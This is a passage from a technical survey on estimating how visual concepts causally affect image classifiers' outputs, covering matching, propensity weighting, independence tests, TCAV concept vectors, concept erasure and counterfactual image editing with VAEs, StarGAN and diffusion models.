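*Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (2021) measured similarity with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. For each of the 30,000 photographs in CelebA-HQ, Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona searched for the code from which the GAN would best reproduce it. They then paired faces labelled female with faces labelled male whose codes were close. They did not edit the photographs, and gender was the only attribute label they used for matching.

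The measure of similarity determines what the pairs have in common. When Singh and colleagues looked up the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph by GAN code alone, a race classifier assigned the neighbours a different race 36.5% of the time. Using distances from a face recognition network instead reduced this to 8.2% but made the backgrounds less alike. For the final pairs, they combined the two measures, which gave a rate of 14.8%.

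Matching discarded most of the collection, partly because the planned test required two pictures of every person. It left 1,000 photographs, 500 of each gender. Gaps between the genders in race, age and smiling shrank considerably, but the gap in makeup did not, probably because the collection contains very few men with makeup to match with the women who wear it.

Singh and colleagues used the pairs to test face recognition systems, which should place two pictures of the same person close together. The systems placed pictures of the same woman further apart than pictures of the same man, and the difference was larger in the matched photographs than in the full set. Confounding had partly hidden the gap, which shows that removing confounding can make an apparent bias larger.

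They also matched on the propensity score, the estimated probability that an image has the concept given everything else known about it. They used logistic regression to predict the label "male" from each GAN code, and accepted pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.1. This left 1,210 photographs and balanced makeup and eyeglasses slightly better.

That regression classified gender correctly in 98.1% of the photographs and misclassified about 570. Two photographs with opposite labels can have scores within 0.1 of each other only if the regression misclassifies one of them or scores both near the decision threshold. This probably explains why only 605 pairs remained. It also suggests that most pairs include a face that is unusual for its label, so an effect estimated from them may not hold for other faces. The problem arises because a GAN code records gender along with the attributes the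 researcher wants to balance.

### Weighting by the probability of having the concept

Weighting uses the propensity score without discarding images. If $e_i$ is the probability that image $i$ has the concept, given its other labels, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[ \frac{C_i\, f(I_i)}{e_i} - \frac{(1-C_i)\, f(I_i)}{1-e_i} \right]$$

Images with unusual combinations of attributes get more weight. In the collection with 90% agreement, an image with B but not A has a propensity score for B of 0.1 and a weight of 10, while an image with both has a weight of 1.11. There are 500 images with B only and 4,500 with both, and after weighting, each group counts as 5,000 images. A is then no more common among images with B than among those without it, and the estimated effect of B is 0.1.

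With one other attribute, weighting gives the same estimate as stratification. With many attributes, the researcher has to model the probabilities, usually by logistic regression. Weighting therefore needs no assumption about how the classifier combines concepts, but it needs a good model of how the concepts occur together. It fails when probabilities approach 0 or 1. If two attributes agree in 99% of images, the rare images where they disagree each have a weight of 100, so one mislabelled image among them counts as a hundred. An image whose true probability is 0.02 should have a weight of 50, but a model that estimates 0.01 gives it a weight of 100.

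### Testing for independence given the true class

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a statistical test for whether a classifier uses a concept at all. The test uses the concept's value in each image, the classifier's output and the true class. If the concept and the output are still dependent among images of the same class, they conclude that the classifier uses the concept.

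The argument relies on Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. In the causal model of Reimers and colleagues, the true class influences the feature, every other feature and the training set. The training set determines the network's weights, and the weights and some of the features produce the output. The class is the only common cause of the feature and the output, so comparing images within a class removes its influence. The output comes after the feature and cannot cause it, so if the two are still dependent within a class, the feature must affect the output.

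They demonstrated this on 10,000 noisy images of either a box or a cross. Seven small patterns appear in every box and in no cross, so a network could tell the classes apart with any one of them. They trained a network with a single filter, which could detect only one pattern, and they could inspect the filter to see which. Across both classes, each of the seven patterns explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the output. Within classes, only the pattern that matched the filter was significantly related to the output, and the p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98. This works because the noise slightly changes how strongly each pattern shows, and only the changes in the detected pattern affect the output.

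Reimers and colleagues tested a classifier for 80 kinds of object on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The object's area mattered for 73 of the 80 kinds, its vertical position for 51 and its horizontal position for 10. The classifier's training included random left-right flips, so a working test should find that horizontal position matters for fewer kinds than vertical position, as this one did.

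The test can handle features that are hard to edit, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion, which dermatologists use in diagnosis. There are many ways to make a symmetric lesion asymmetric, and doing so would also change its area, colour and border. Reimers and colleagues found that a classifier's score for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, depended on symmetry (p = 0.022), but found no such dependence for melanoma (p = 0.632).

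However, the test gives only a yes or no answer, so it cannot rank concepts, and with few images a "no" is weak evidence that the classifier ignores a concept. Reimers and colleagues used 120 photographs to test whether a bird classifier relied on the yellow patches and white throats that distinguish two species of sparrow. The p-values were between 0.33 and 0.45, and they concluded that neither marking was relevant. With so few photographs, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

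A positive result is also ambiguous, because concepts may still occur together within a class. If lipstick and heavy makeup are correlated among photographs of women, a classifier that uses only makeup will appear to use lipstick. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* that their causal model splits an image into independent features, whereas meaningful features share information. The length of a lesion's border, for example, carries information about its area. A researcher could condition on other labels as well as on the class, but this again requires complete labels and overlap.

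The result also depends on the choice of statistical test. In the 2021 study, Reimers and colleagues applied three tests to 23 classifier outputs, using four features that should carry little or no useful information, such as the orientation of the lesion in the picture. Each test was therefore run 92 times, which should produce about one false positive at the 1% significance level. Partial correlation, which detects only linear relationships, gave 1 positive result. A test based on decision trees gave 4, and the kernel-based Hilbert-Schmidt test, which detects more general relationships, gave 12. More than half of these 17 positive results involved the image's ID number, which may carry some information if it reflects where an image came from.

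Newer tests may suit concept effects better. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a test that checks only whether the average outcome changes with a variable when other variables are held fixed. CaCE is also a difference between averages, so a concept that only made outputs more variable would count as having no effect under both.

### Can researchers list all the confounders?

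Goyal and colleagues' doubt that every confounder can be listed applies to all of these methods. The neighbourhood, the season and the photographer's taste may all influence which objects appear together in a photograph, and a researcher can't record every such influence.

A classifier receives only pixels, so the photographer's taste can affect its output only by changing what is in the picture. A researcher who had labels for all the visible content that the classifier responds to could therefore hold that content fixed and ignore why its elements occur together. Studies of how people react to photographs don't have this advantage, since people also respond to things outside the picture.

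The reply is correct, but the list is still hard to write because it requires knowing what the classifier responds to, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Some of what the classifier responds to may have no name. Reimers and colleagues explain their sparrow result by pointing to adversarial examples as evidence that networks often use complex features that people find hard to interpret. Labels are also coarse. "Eyeglasses" covers both clear and tinted lenses, and a classifier may respond to them differently.

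A researcher can partly check whether the labels are complete by comparing the classifier's outputs on images with identical labels. A classifier always gives the same output for the same pixels, so any spread in these outputs must come from unlabelled content, though that content may not be correlated with the concept of interest. A small spread suggests that the labels capture most of what the classifier uses, but the check misses unlabelled content that always accompanies a labelled concept. For example, if glare appeared on every pair of eyeglasses, it would add nothing to the spread, and the estimate for eyeglasses would still include its effect.

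### Why image features make poor controls

Estimates of a concept's effect can go wrong when they account for unlabelled content by holding fixed the features that a pretrained network extracts from each image, because the concept is part of the image too. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) shows this in a study of how the skin tone of people in Instagram posts affects the number of likes. The outcome is a human response rather than a classifier's output, but the same problem applies to classifiers.

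Their starting point is double machine learning, a flexible form of regression. One model predicts the outcome $Y$ from the control variables, and another predicts the concept $T$ from them. The researcher subtracts both predictions and relates what is left of the outcome, $\tilde{Y}$, to what is left of the concept, $\tilde{T}$:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{T}_i \tilde{Y}_i}{\sum_i \tilde{T}_i^2}$$

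This works if the controls contain the confounders but not the concept. The features from a general-purpose image network encode everything conspicuous in a picture, including skin tone. The second model can then predict the concept from features that encode the concept itself, which leaves little variation in $\tilde{T}$. If the features revealed the concept perfectly, $\tilde{T}$ would be zero for every image and the formula would be zero divided by zero. Overlap would fail completely, since no two images with the same features could differ in the concept.

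Using an image classifier's own last-layer activations as controls would fail for an even simpler reason. These activations determine the output exactly, so $\tilde{Y}$ would be zero and every concept would appear to have no effect.

Liu and colleagues measured the resulting error in simulations with known effects between −0.3 and 0.3. The root-mean-square error was 0.168 with no controls and 0.317 with double machine learning using standard image features, so adjusting for these features was worse than not adjusting at all. They then trained a network to produce features with less information about skin tone. To do this, they made a recoloured copy of each photograph, penalised features that differed between the copy and the original, and subtracted the direction in which the two still differed. The error fell to 0.052. When they tested the method's components, however, the trained network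 had an error of 0.050 without the two main steps for removing skin tone and 0.043 with them, so those steps may account for little of the improvement.

On 232,089 real posts, the estimated effect of darker skin was +74 likes with no controls, −1,455 with standard features and −522 with the corrected features (95% confidence interval −1,070 to +26). The true effect is unknown, but in the analysis with standard features, the outcome model predicted likes slightly worse than the overall average did, which is a warning sign. Liu and colleagues recommend checking for this before trusting an estimate. They also stress that the recoloured pictures only help to train the features. The estimate still comes from real posts and still assumes that the features cover all the confounders.

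### Concept vectors and TCAV

Another family of methods uses concept labels to find a direction inside the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known one, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To measure how much stripes matter to a zebra classifier, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Collect some images of striped things and some random images. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures of a concept.
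2. Run them through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that one chosen layer passes to the next.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if its activations moved slightly along $v$.
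5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

If $a(x)$ is the vector of activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the zebra score, the rate in step 4 is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Any set of images produces a vector, so the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

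The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative, not its size. A concept that raises the zebra score slightly on every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it a lot on 80% of them gets 0.8. The problem is most extreme in the last hidden layer. Most networks calculate the raw class score as a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the derivative is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could use the magnitudes instead.

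Changing activations is an intervention inside the network. It also differs from changing the concept in an image because the researcher learned the concept vector from observational labels. If the striped examples also tend to contain grass, the vector may point partly towards grass.

The three-concept example shows how much correlated labels can change a concept vector. Suppose the activations represent A along one direction, $u_A$, and B along a perpendicular direction, $u_B$, and the output rises by 0.5 per unit along the first and 0.1 along the second. A simple concept vector is the average activation of images with the concept minus that of images without it. Since A is 80 percentage points more common when B is present, the vector for B is $u_B + 0.8u_A$. The derivative of the output along this vector is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the ConExp of B. If the classifier ignored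 B, the derivative would still be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and B would get a TCAV score of 1. Goyal and colleagues found this kind of error in TCAV scores in tests where the true effects were known.

The vector for A tilts towards B in the same way, so the two vectors are only 13 degrees apart although the underlying directions are perpendicular. The linear classifier in TCAV's original method can do better than a difference of averages. If the activations record both concepts without noise, it can recognise B from $u_B$ alone, and the tilt disappears. With noise, A also helps predict B, so the classifier uses $u_A$ as well. For example, if the noise in each direction has the same variance as the concept, a least-squares classifier produces a vector with about 0.6 units of $u_A$ for each unit of $u_B$.

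Kim and colleagues noticed that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, which they considered natural. They suggest training a vector to separate one concept's examples from the other's, which gives the direction from black hair to brown. This helps compare two alternatives, but it doesn't isolate a concept from everything that accompanies it.

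### Separating and erasing concept vectors

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to undo the tilt after training. They computed vectors for all 40 CelebA attributes in the usual way and found clusters that followed the correlations in the labels. The vectors for smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth pointed in similar directions, for example. They then adjusted all the vectors together to minimise

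$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CAV} + \alpha \left\| VV^\top - I \right\|^2$$

The first term measures how well the vectors fit the concept labels. The rows of $V$ are the vectors and $I$ is the identity matrix, so the second term is zero only if all the vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. For one network, values between 0.0001 and 1 made the vectors almost perfectly perpendicular without reducing how well they separated images with and without each concept. Much larger values produced perpendicular vectors that no longer matched their concepts. These results are averages over the concepts, and the vector for "Young" became noticeably worse while the one for "Pale Skin" improved.

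Erogullari and colleagues also tested using the vectors to change activations. They stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair colour classifier would learn to rely on it. To create a correlated concept, they added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a stamp and 10% of those without. Removing the original stamp vector from the activations made the classifier slightly more accurate on stamped photographs but much less accurate on clean ones. When they removed the adjusted vector instead, the classifier did well on both. In a separate test with an image generator, the original necktie vector also added moustaches and eyeglasses, while the adjusted one added only a necktie.

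These results show that the adjustment can help, but perpendicular vectors aren't necessarily correct. In the two-concept example, turning both vectors by the same amount recovers $u_A$ and $u_B$. If the vector for A instead stays at $u_A + 0.8u_B$ and only the vector for B moves, the vector for B becomes $u_B - 0.8u_A$. This is perpendicular to the vector for A, but the output falls by 0.3 along it even though B raises the output. Some concepts also should not have perpendicular vectors. For example, if a network represents smiles partly by the shape of the cheeks, its directions for smiles and cheek shape should overlap.

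Concept erasure removes the information about a concept from a network's activations. In principle, one could also estimate a concept's effect by erasing it, running the rest of the network and measuring how the output changes. Avitan and colleagues tested whether one attribute can be removed without damaging others, but they didn't measure outputs. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to represent CelebA photographs. Their method repeatedly trains a small classifier to detect the attribute and shifts each representation to make detection harder, moving only in directions in which the representations of similar photographs naturally vary. They counted an erasure as acceptable if the accuracy of detecting five other attributes fell by no more than a set limit.

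When those five were the attributes least correlated with the erased one, the method stayed within the limit of 1 percentage point for 39 of the 40 attributes and within the limit of 3 points for all 40. When they were the most correlated, those counts fell to 19 and 34. The counts for the strongest earlier method were 15 and 29 with the least correlated attributes, and 2 and 15 with the most correlated. Three older methods stayed within the limits for many attributes, but they left enough information for a new classifier to predict the erased attribute 4 to 7 points better than guessing. Each test used only 300 photographs, so a difference of a point or two for any single attribute could be chance, but the drop from 39 to 19 is too large to explain that way. At the 1-point limit, erasing an attribute did unacceptable damage in 21 of the 40 cases to the attributes a researcher would most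 need to separate from it.

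## Estimating effects from edited and generated images

Stratification breaks down when a collection has too few photographs of one attribute without another. An image editor can supply the missing ones. The researcher takes an image, makes a second version that differs in one concept, runs the classifier on both, and averages the difference in output over many such pairs:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases} f(I_i^{+}) - f(I_i) & \text{if image } i \text{ lacks the concept} \\ f(I_i) - f(I_i^{-}) & \text{if image } i \text{ has it} \end{cases}$$

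Here $I_i^{+}$ is the image with the concept added and $I_i^{-}$ is the image with it removed. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to estimate CaCE, and most other interventional estimates are variations on it.

Pairs also reduce random error. The two images in a pair share a pose, a background and lighting, so most of the variation in the classifier's output cancels. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.01. The stratified comparison with 90% agreement between attributes needed 10,000 photographs for the same precision. But adding more pairs doesn't reduce an editor's systematic errors.

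CaCE requires edits in both directions, because adding a concept and removing it can have different average effects. In the earlier example, B raises the output by 0.4 only when A is present, and its CaCE is 0.2. Removing B from the images that have it gives an average effect of 0.33, since most of those images also contain A. Adding B to the images that lack it gives 0.14. Both numbers are correct for the images they were measured on, but a ranking that uses removals for some concepts and additions for others compares effects measured on different populations.

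### Rendering, pasting and removing

A researcher who controls the program that draws the images can change one setting and redraw each image. Goyal and colleagues redrew each of their coloured bars in the other colour, keeping its position and width the same. The average difference in the classifier's output between the two versions is the exact CaCE for the tested images. They call this the ground-truth CaCE and use it to check other estimates.

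For more realistic pictures, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and position. The counterfactual of a picture with the dog is the original photograph, so there is no need to guess what the dog covers. They chose bathrooms and showers because classifiers easily confuse the two. When two scenes were easy to tell apart, the networks tended to ignore the pasted object and its effect was zero.

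The result is exact only for the particular intervention, such as pasting this cut-out dog in this place. A real dog asleep on the bath mat may have a different effect, because the cut-out has sharp edges and the wrong lighting, and a classifier may respond to those as well as to the dog.

Removing an object from an ordinary photograph gives less control, because something has to fill the hole. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. A language model that accepts images lists the things it finds in a photograph, a segmentation model outlines each one, and an inpainting model replaces them one at a time with plausible background. The removed concept's score for that photograph is the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original prediction, and averages over many photographs describe the classifier as a whole. The method needs no concept labels and no access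 to the network's internals.

These averages cover only images that contain the concept, so they correspond to the 0.33 in the example rather than the 0.2. One measure that Russo and colleagues report, the percentage drop in confidence, also counts any rise as zero. If removing an object raised the confidence by 10% in half the images and lowered it by 10% in the other half, this measure would give an average drop of 5% instead of zero.

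One removed object can also contain another. In an example by Russo and colleagues, removing "parrot" or "plumage" from pictures of macaws caused very large drops in the classifier's confidence, while removing "beak" or "eye" caused small ones. They suggest that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the shape of the beak and eyes. But removing the parrot also removes its beak and eyes, along with much of the picture, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these concepts.

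### Variational autoencoders

Goyal and colleagues wanted a method for concepts that can't be cut out of an image or pasted in, such as a person's gender. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training keeps the codes close to a simple, known distribution, so a researcher can also draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a new image.

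Their VAE is conditional, so both networks also receive the image's class and concept labels. Since the concept label already specifies whether the face has eyeglasses, the code ideally describes only the rest of the face. Changing that label while keeping the code then changes only the eyeglasses. Goyal and colleagues compute CaCE from such a VAE in two ways.

Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder:

1. Draw a random code $z$ and choose a class label.
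2. Decode $z$ once with the concept label set to 1 and once with it set to 0.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Repeat with many random codes and average the differences.

EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image:

1. Encode the image together with its class and concept labels, and sample a code from the distribution that the encoder returns.
2. Decode this code with the concept label flipped.
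3. Compare the classifier's output on the result with its output on the original image, subtracting so that the difference is always "with" minus "without".
4. Average over all the images of interest.

Dec-CaCE averages over images produced by the decoder, so its estimate describes the images that the VAE generates. If the VAE rarely generates people with hats, they barely affect the estimate, even if they are common in the photographs that the classifier will be used on. EncDec-CaCE estimates the effect for whichever real images the researcher selects. An engineer can therefore apply it to the photographs that a classifier gets wrong, which isn't possible with Dec-CaCE because it generates images from random codes.

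Editing also gives a difference for each image. Goyal and colleagues trained one classifier to tell women from men on a subset of CelebA in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore eyeglasses. For one face with eyeglasses, the classifier's probability for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 on the decoded version without them, a difference of 0.48. For a classifier trained on a subset in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore eyeglasses, the same kind of edit to another face changed the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

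Both calculations depend on how well the VAE separates the concept from everything else. If the code still contains information about the eyeglasses, the decoder may use that instead of the label, and the estimate will be too small. The estimate will be too large if the decoder has learned from correlated photographs to change other things along with the concept. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a VAE that generates cars when the label is set to bicycles. They expect their method to reduce confounding but not eliminate it.

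There are two proposed checks for a VAE. The first treats the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect on any accurate classifier. On coloured handwritten digits, the estimated effect was 0.152, and the highest possible value was about 0.2. The second adds a meaningless mark to a random half of the images, which should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. A VAE that fails either check is probably unreliable. The second is easy to pass because the mark is independent of everything else in the images, so passing it doesn't show whether the VAE could separate correlated concepts such as lipstick and makeup.

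### Image-to-image translation

VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures. Image-to-image translation avoids much of the blur by changing a photograph directly instead of rebuilding it from a short code. StarGAN, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a single network that takes a face and a list of requested attributes, such as blond hair, and returns an altered face. It is trained to produce faces that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs and in which a classifier detects the requested attributes, and to recover the original photograph when it translates an altered face back to its original attributes.

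The last goal discourages StarGAN from changing the pose or the identity, because it couldn't then restore them. But the goal still allows changes that StarGAN can reverse. If the blond people in the training photographs usually wear makeup, the network can add makeup along with the blond hair, then remove both when it reconstructs the original photograph.

Nobody can compute the exact effect of hair colour for photographs of real people, so Goyal and colleagues approximated it with StarGAN. They replaced the VAE in the EncDec-CaCE procedure with StarGAN, changed the hair colour in every test face, and averaged the difference in the classifier's output. Agreement between the StarGAN and VAE estimates is some evidence that both are right, but both models learned from correlated face photographs, so they could share an error.

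### Diffusion editing and gradual interventions

StarGAN can change only the attributes that were labeled in its training data. Newer editors are diffusion models that accept a written instruction. They produce an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by both the photograph being edited and the instruction.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use such an editor to change a concept gradually. At each step, the editor predicts the noise to remove both with the instruction and without it, and combines the two predictions:

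$$\bar{e} = e(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\,e(z_t, c) - e(z_t, \varnothing)\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly cleaned image, $c$ is the instruction, and $\varnothing$ is an empty instruction. The guidance scale $s$ sets the strength of the instruction. At 0 the instruction has no influence, at 1 the editor uses its ordinary prediction for the instruction, and higher values exaggerate the instruction's effect. A second scale, which Penzel and Denzler hold fixed, controls how closely the result resembles the original photograph.

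For one picture of a dog, they used the instruction "change the fur color to black" and raised $s$ from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15. This gives 92 versions of the picture, in which the fur gradually darkens. They then run the classifier on every version and summarise the changes in its output with a score that they call the expected property gradient magnitude:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[|\nabla_X|\right] = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\nabla_x f(I_x)\right|$$

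$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of strengths, $I_x$ is the version at strength $x$, and the gradient is approximately the change in output from one version to the next. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

Penzel and Denzler describe the score as an extension of CaCE. With only two versions of an image, the score reduces to $|f(I_1) - f(I_0)|$, the size of the difference between their outputs. CaCE averages the signed differences, so its magnitude equals the average score only if the concept changes the output in the same direction on every image. In the earlier example, where eyeglasses have opposite effects on two halves of the faces, CaCE is zero but the average score is not.

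The absolute value also matters within a series. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier and a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The predicted age might rise as the hair turns grey and then fall as it turns white, since some young people dye their hair white or platinum blond. Comparing only brown with white would show almost no effect, while the score would count both changes. However, the score doesn't show the direction of the changes, so readers also need a plot of the whole series.

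Scores for different concepts are also hard to compare. Spreading the same change over twice as many steps halves the score, and steps of fur colour and background brightness have no common unit. Even for one concept, the same guidance scale had different effects on different photographs. Some animals' fur changed early in the series, and others' changed much later.

Penzel and Denzler distinguish a systematic response from noise by shuffling the order of the outputs 10,000 times and recomputing the score each time. If the output follows the edit, neighbouring versions have similar outputs, so shuffling changes the score. They call a result significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled series give a score as extreme as the original. The test can't identify the cause of the response. If the dog's eyes also brightened gradually as its fur darkened, a classifier that responded only to the eyes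 would still produce a significant result.

#### Cats, dogs and fur colour

Penzel and Denzler tested the method on classifiers whose training data they had manipulated. They used a visual question-answering model to sort photographs of cats and dogs by whether the animal had dark fur. They then trained one network on all the photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The two biased networks were about 93% accurate on test images with the same pairing of colour and animal as in their training data, but only 46% and 48% accurate on the opposite pairing.

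The table gives their scores. The last column uses the average output over ten photographs of dark cats, whose fur the editor gradually turned white.

| Training photographs | Fur, one dog | Background, same dog | Fur, ten cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | 0.0064 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | 0.0121 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | 0.0108 |

Changing the fur reversed the predictions of both biased networks but not those of the unbiased one. On the single dog, though, the networks' scores for fur were almost equal. If the unbiased network's score covers all 92 versions, its output changed by a total of about 0.9. Its probability for "cat" never reached 0.5, so the output must have moved back and forth, and the score includes every change. The scores for the ten cats distinguish the networks better, because averaging the outputs before scoring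 removes some of these fluctuations.

All the background scores were statistically significant, including the smallest, 0.00006. Significance here means that the output followed the edit, however slightly.

#### Hair colour, skin lesions and toy animals

In a second experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained eight kinds of network to sort CelebA faces into young and old, once from random initial weights and once from weights already trained on ImageNet. After each of 100 passes through the data, they computed the score on a series of images in which one young person's hair gradually turns grey. For all eight kinds, the pretrained version had the higher average score.

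The scores also fluctuated strongly. In the network examined most closely, greying the hair changed the prediction after some training passes and not after others, although the network always classified the original photograph correctly. A network's reliance on a concept for a given image can therefore change late in training. The experiment used only one photograph, so it can't show whether the network's average reliance changed as much.

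The score doesn't require a diffusion editor. In a collection of skin lesion images, colourful patches often appear next to harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into ten pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. They trained each of four kinds of network twice, once on data in which half of the moles had patches and once on data without any. The scores ranged from 0.0021 to 0.0053 for the networks trained with patches and from 0.00001 to 0.0006 for the others. For one of the networks trained with patches, adding them to the melanoma pictures changed the average prediction from melanoma to harmless.

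The last experiment used unedited photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus, each rotated on a turntable, and measured how well CLIP matched the photographs to written descriptions. CLIP matched the toys to the correct animal best when they stood sideways to the camera and worst when they faced towards or away from it. Physical interventions like this avoid the errors of an image editor, but they are possible for few concepts.

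### Edits steered by the classifier

The methods so far begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. Another group of methods uses the classifier's own gradient to find a change that alters its prediction. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, encode a photograph as a latent code $z$ and repeatedly move the code in the direction that raises the classifier's output:

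$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

$G$ is a generator that turns codes into images, and $\eta$ is the size of each step. The search stops when the output reaches a target. In tests on CelebA, the target was 0.75 for faces that began below 0.5. For the others, the search moved the code in the opposite direction, with a target of 0.25. Changing the code rather than individual pixels helps avoid adversarial examples, because the result stays close to the faces that the generator can produce.

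Goldwasser and Hooker then describe each edit with importance scores. They train a simple model $g_a$ to predict each CelebA attribute $a$ from the latent code, and compute

$$\phi_a = g_a(x') - g_a(x)$$

where $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered face. Averages over 100 faces, with signs that account for the direction of the change, describe the classifier as a whole. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows scored highly for classifiers of youth, attractiveness and gender.

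An importance score measures how much an attribute changed as the prediction changed, not how much the attribute contributed to that change. Suppose a classifier responds to makeup and ignores lipstick, but the generator usually draws them together. The search would add both, and both would get high scores, even though the CaCE for lipstick would be zero. The attribute models could cause the same error on their own, since they learned from CelebA's correlated labels.

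The scores also miss attributes that have no label. One edit for the gender classifier visibly shortened a person's hair, but no score recorded it because CelebA has no label for hair length. Goldwasser and Hooker suspect that "wavy hair" scored highly because it was the closest available label.

*CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) uses a diffusion model for a similar search and restricts the change to a few of the classifier's internal channels, which it treats as concepts and illustrates with example images. The classifier's gradient selects the channels, so researchers can't use this selection to measure a concept they chose in advance. With 20 channels, between 82% and 85% of the edits produced the intended class, compared with 92% to 96% when the search could use every channel. Because no true counterfactual was available, Motzkus and colleagues judged the edits by this success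 rate and by how closely they resembled the original images.

Oueslati and colleagues instead build a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model, which lets users switch concepts on and off. Their editor preserves correlations between features, but estimating the average effect of one concept requires breaking them.

#### Steered edits as a source of hypotheses

Steered edits can suggest concepts that a researcher would not have thought to test. Zablocki and colleagues use them to make pairs of images between which the classifier's prediction changes. A vision-language model describes the differences, and a language model condenses the descriptions into a list of candidate concepts. An editor then adds or removes each candidate in a set of images to estimate its CaCE.

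They tested the system on a classifier that predicts whether a car can turn right. The classifier had wrongly learned from its training data that vehicles in the left lane prevent a right turn. Language models guessing possible biases without seeing the steered edits never suggested the left lane. The full system did, and it estimated a CaCE of 45% for dense traffic in that lane.

In this work the classifier outputs either 0 or 1, so CaCE is the share of images assigned to the class only when the concept is present, minus the share assigned to it only when the concept is absent. For a classifier of old and young faces, glasses had a CaCE of 11.5% for "old". The classifier labelled 16.0% of the images "old" only with glasses, and therefore 4.5% "old" only without them.

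Glasses had the largest CaCE of the six concepts that Zablocki and colleagues tested, but only the fifth-strongest statistical association with the classifier's output. A receding hairline had the strongest association but the smallest CaCE, at 2.0%. Glasses and hairline together had a CaCE of 24.6%, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Many faces were probably too far from the decision threshold for one change to reverse the prediction, so a small CaCE doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier ignores a concept.

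### What the edits have to get right

Failed edits may also explain the disagreement over hairlines, since an editor can draw glasses on a face more easily than it can move a hairline. When an edit fails, the concept appears to have no effect, even if it has one. Estimates from edited images rest on three assumptions, and the first is that the edit changes the concept.

If an editor succeeds on 60% of images and leaves the rest unchanged, the estimate is 60% of the true effect. Different success rates can therefore reverse the ranking of two concepts. A concept with an effect of 0.30 and a success rate of 60% gets an estimate of 0.18, while a concept with an effect of 0.20 and a success rate of 95% gets 0.19.

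Another experiment by Zablocki and colleagues suggests how large this error can be. They trained classifiers on computer-drawn scenes to detect a simple property, such as whether the scene contains a metal object. In 11 of 12 cases, their system ranked the correct rule first. If a classifier followed its rule perfectly and every edit succeeded, the CaCE of the rule would be 100%. The estimates for the 11 rules ranged from 24% to 72% and were lowest for metal and rubber objects. The classifiers' mistakes may explain some of the shortfall, but the scenes also contain several objects, so an editor that removes one metal object will often leave another behind.

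The second assumption is that the edit changes nothing else the classifier responds to. Editors that redraw the whole image are especially likely to violate it. *V-SEAM* (2025) measured how similar edited images were to their originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Redrawing the whole image with a diffusion model gave similarities of 0.62 and 0.69 in two comparisons, while editing only the relevant region gave 0.90 and 0.92. Even an edit with high similarity can violate the assumption, because a small unintended change can greatly affect the classifier's output.

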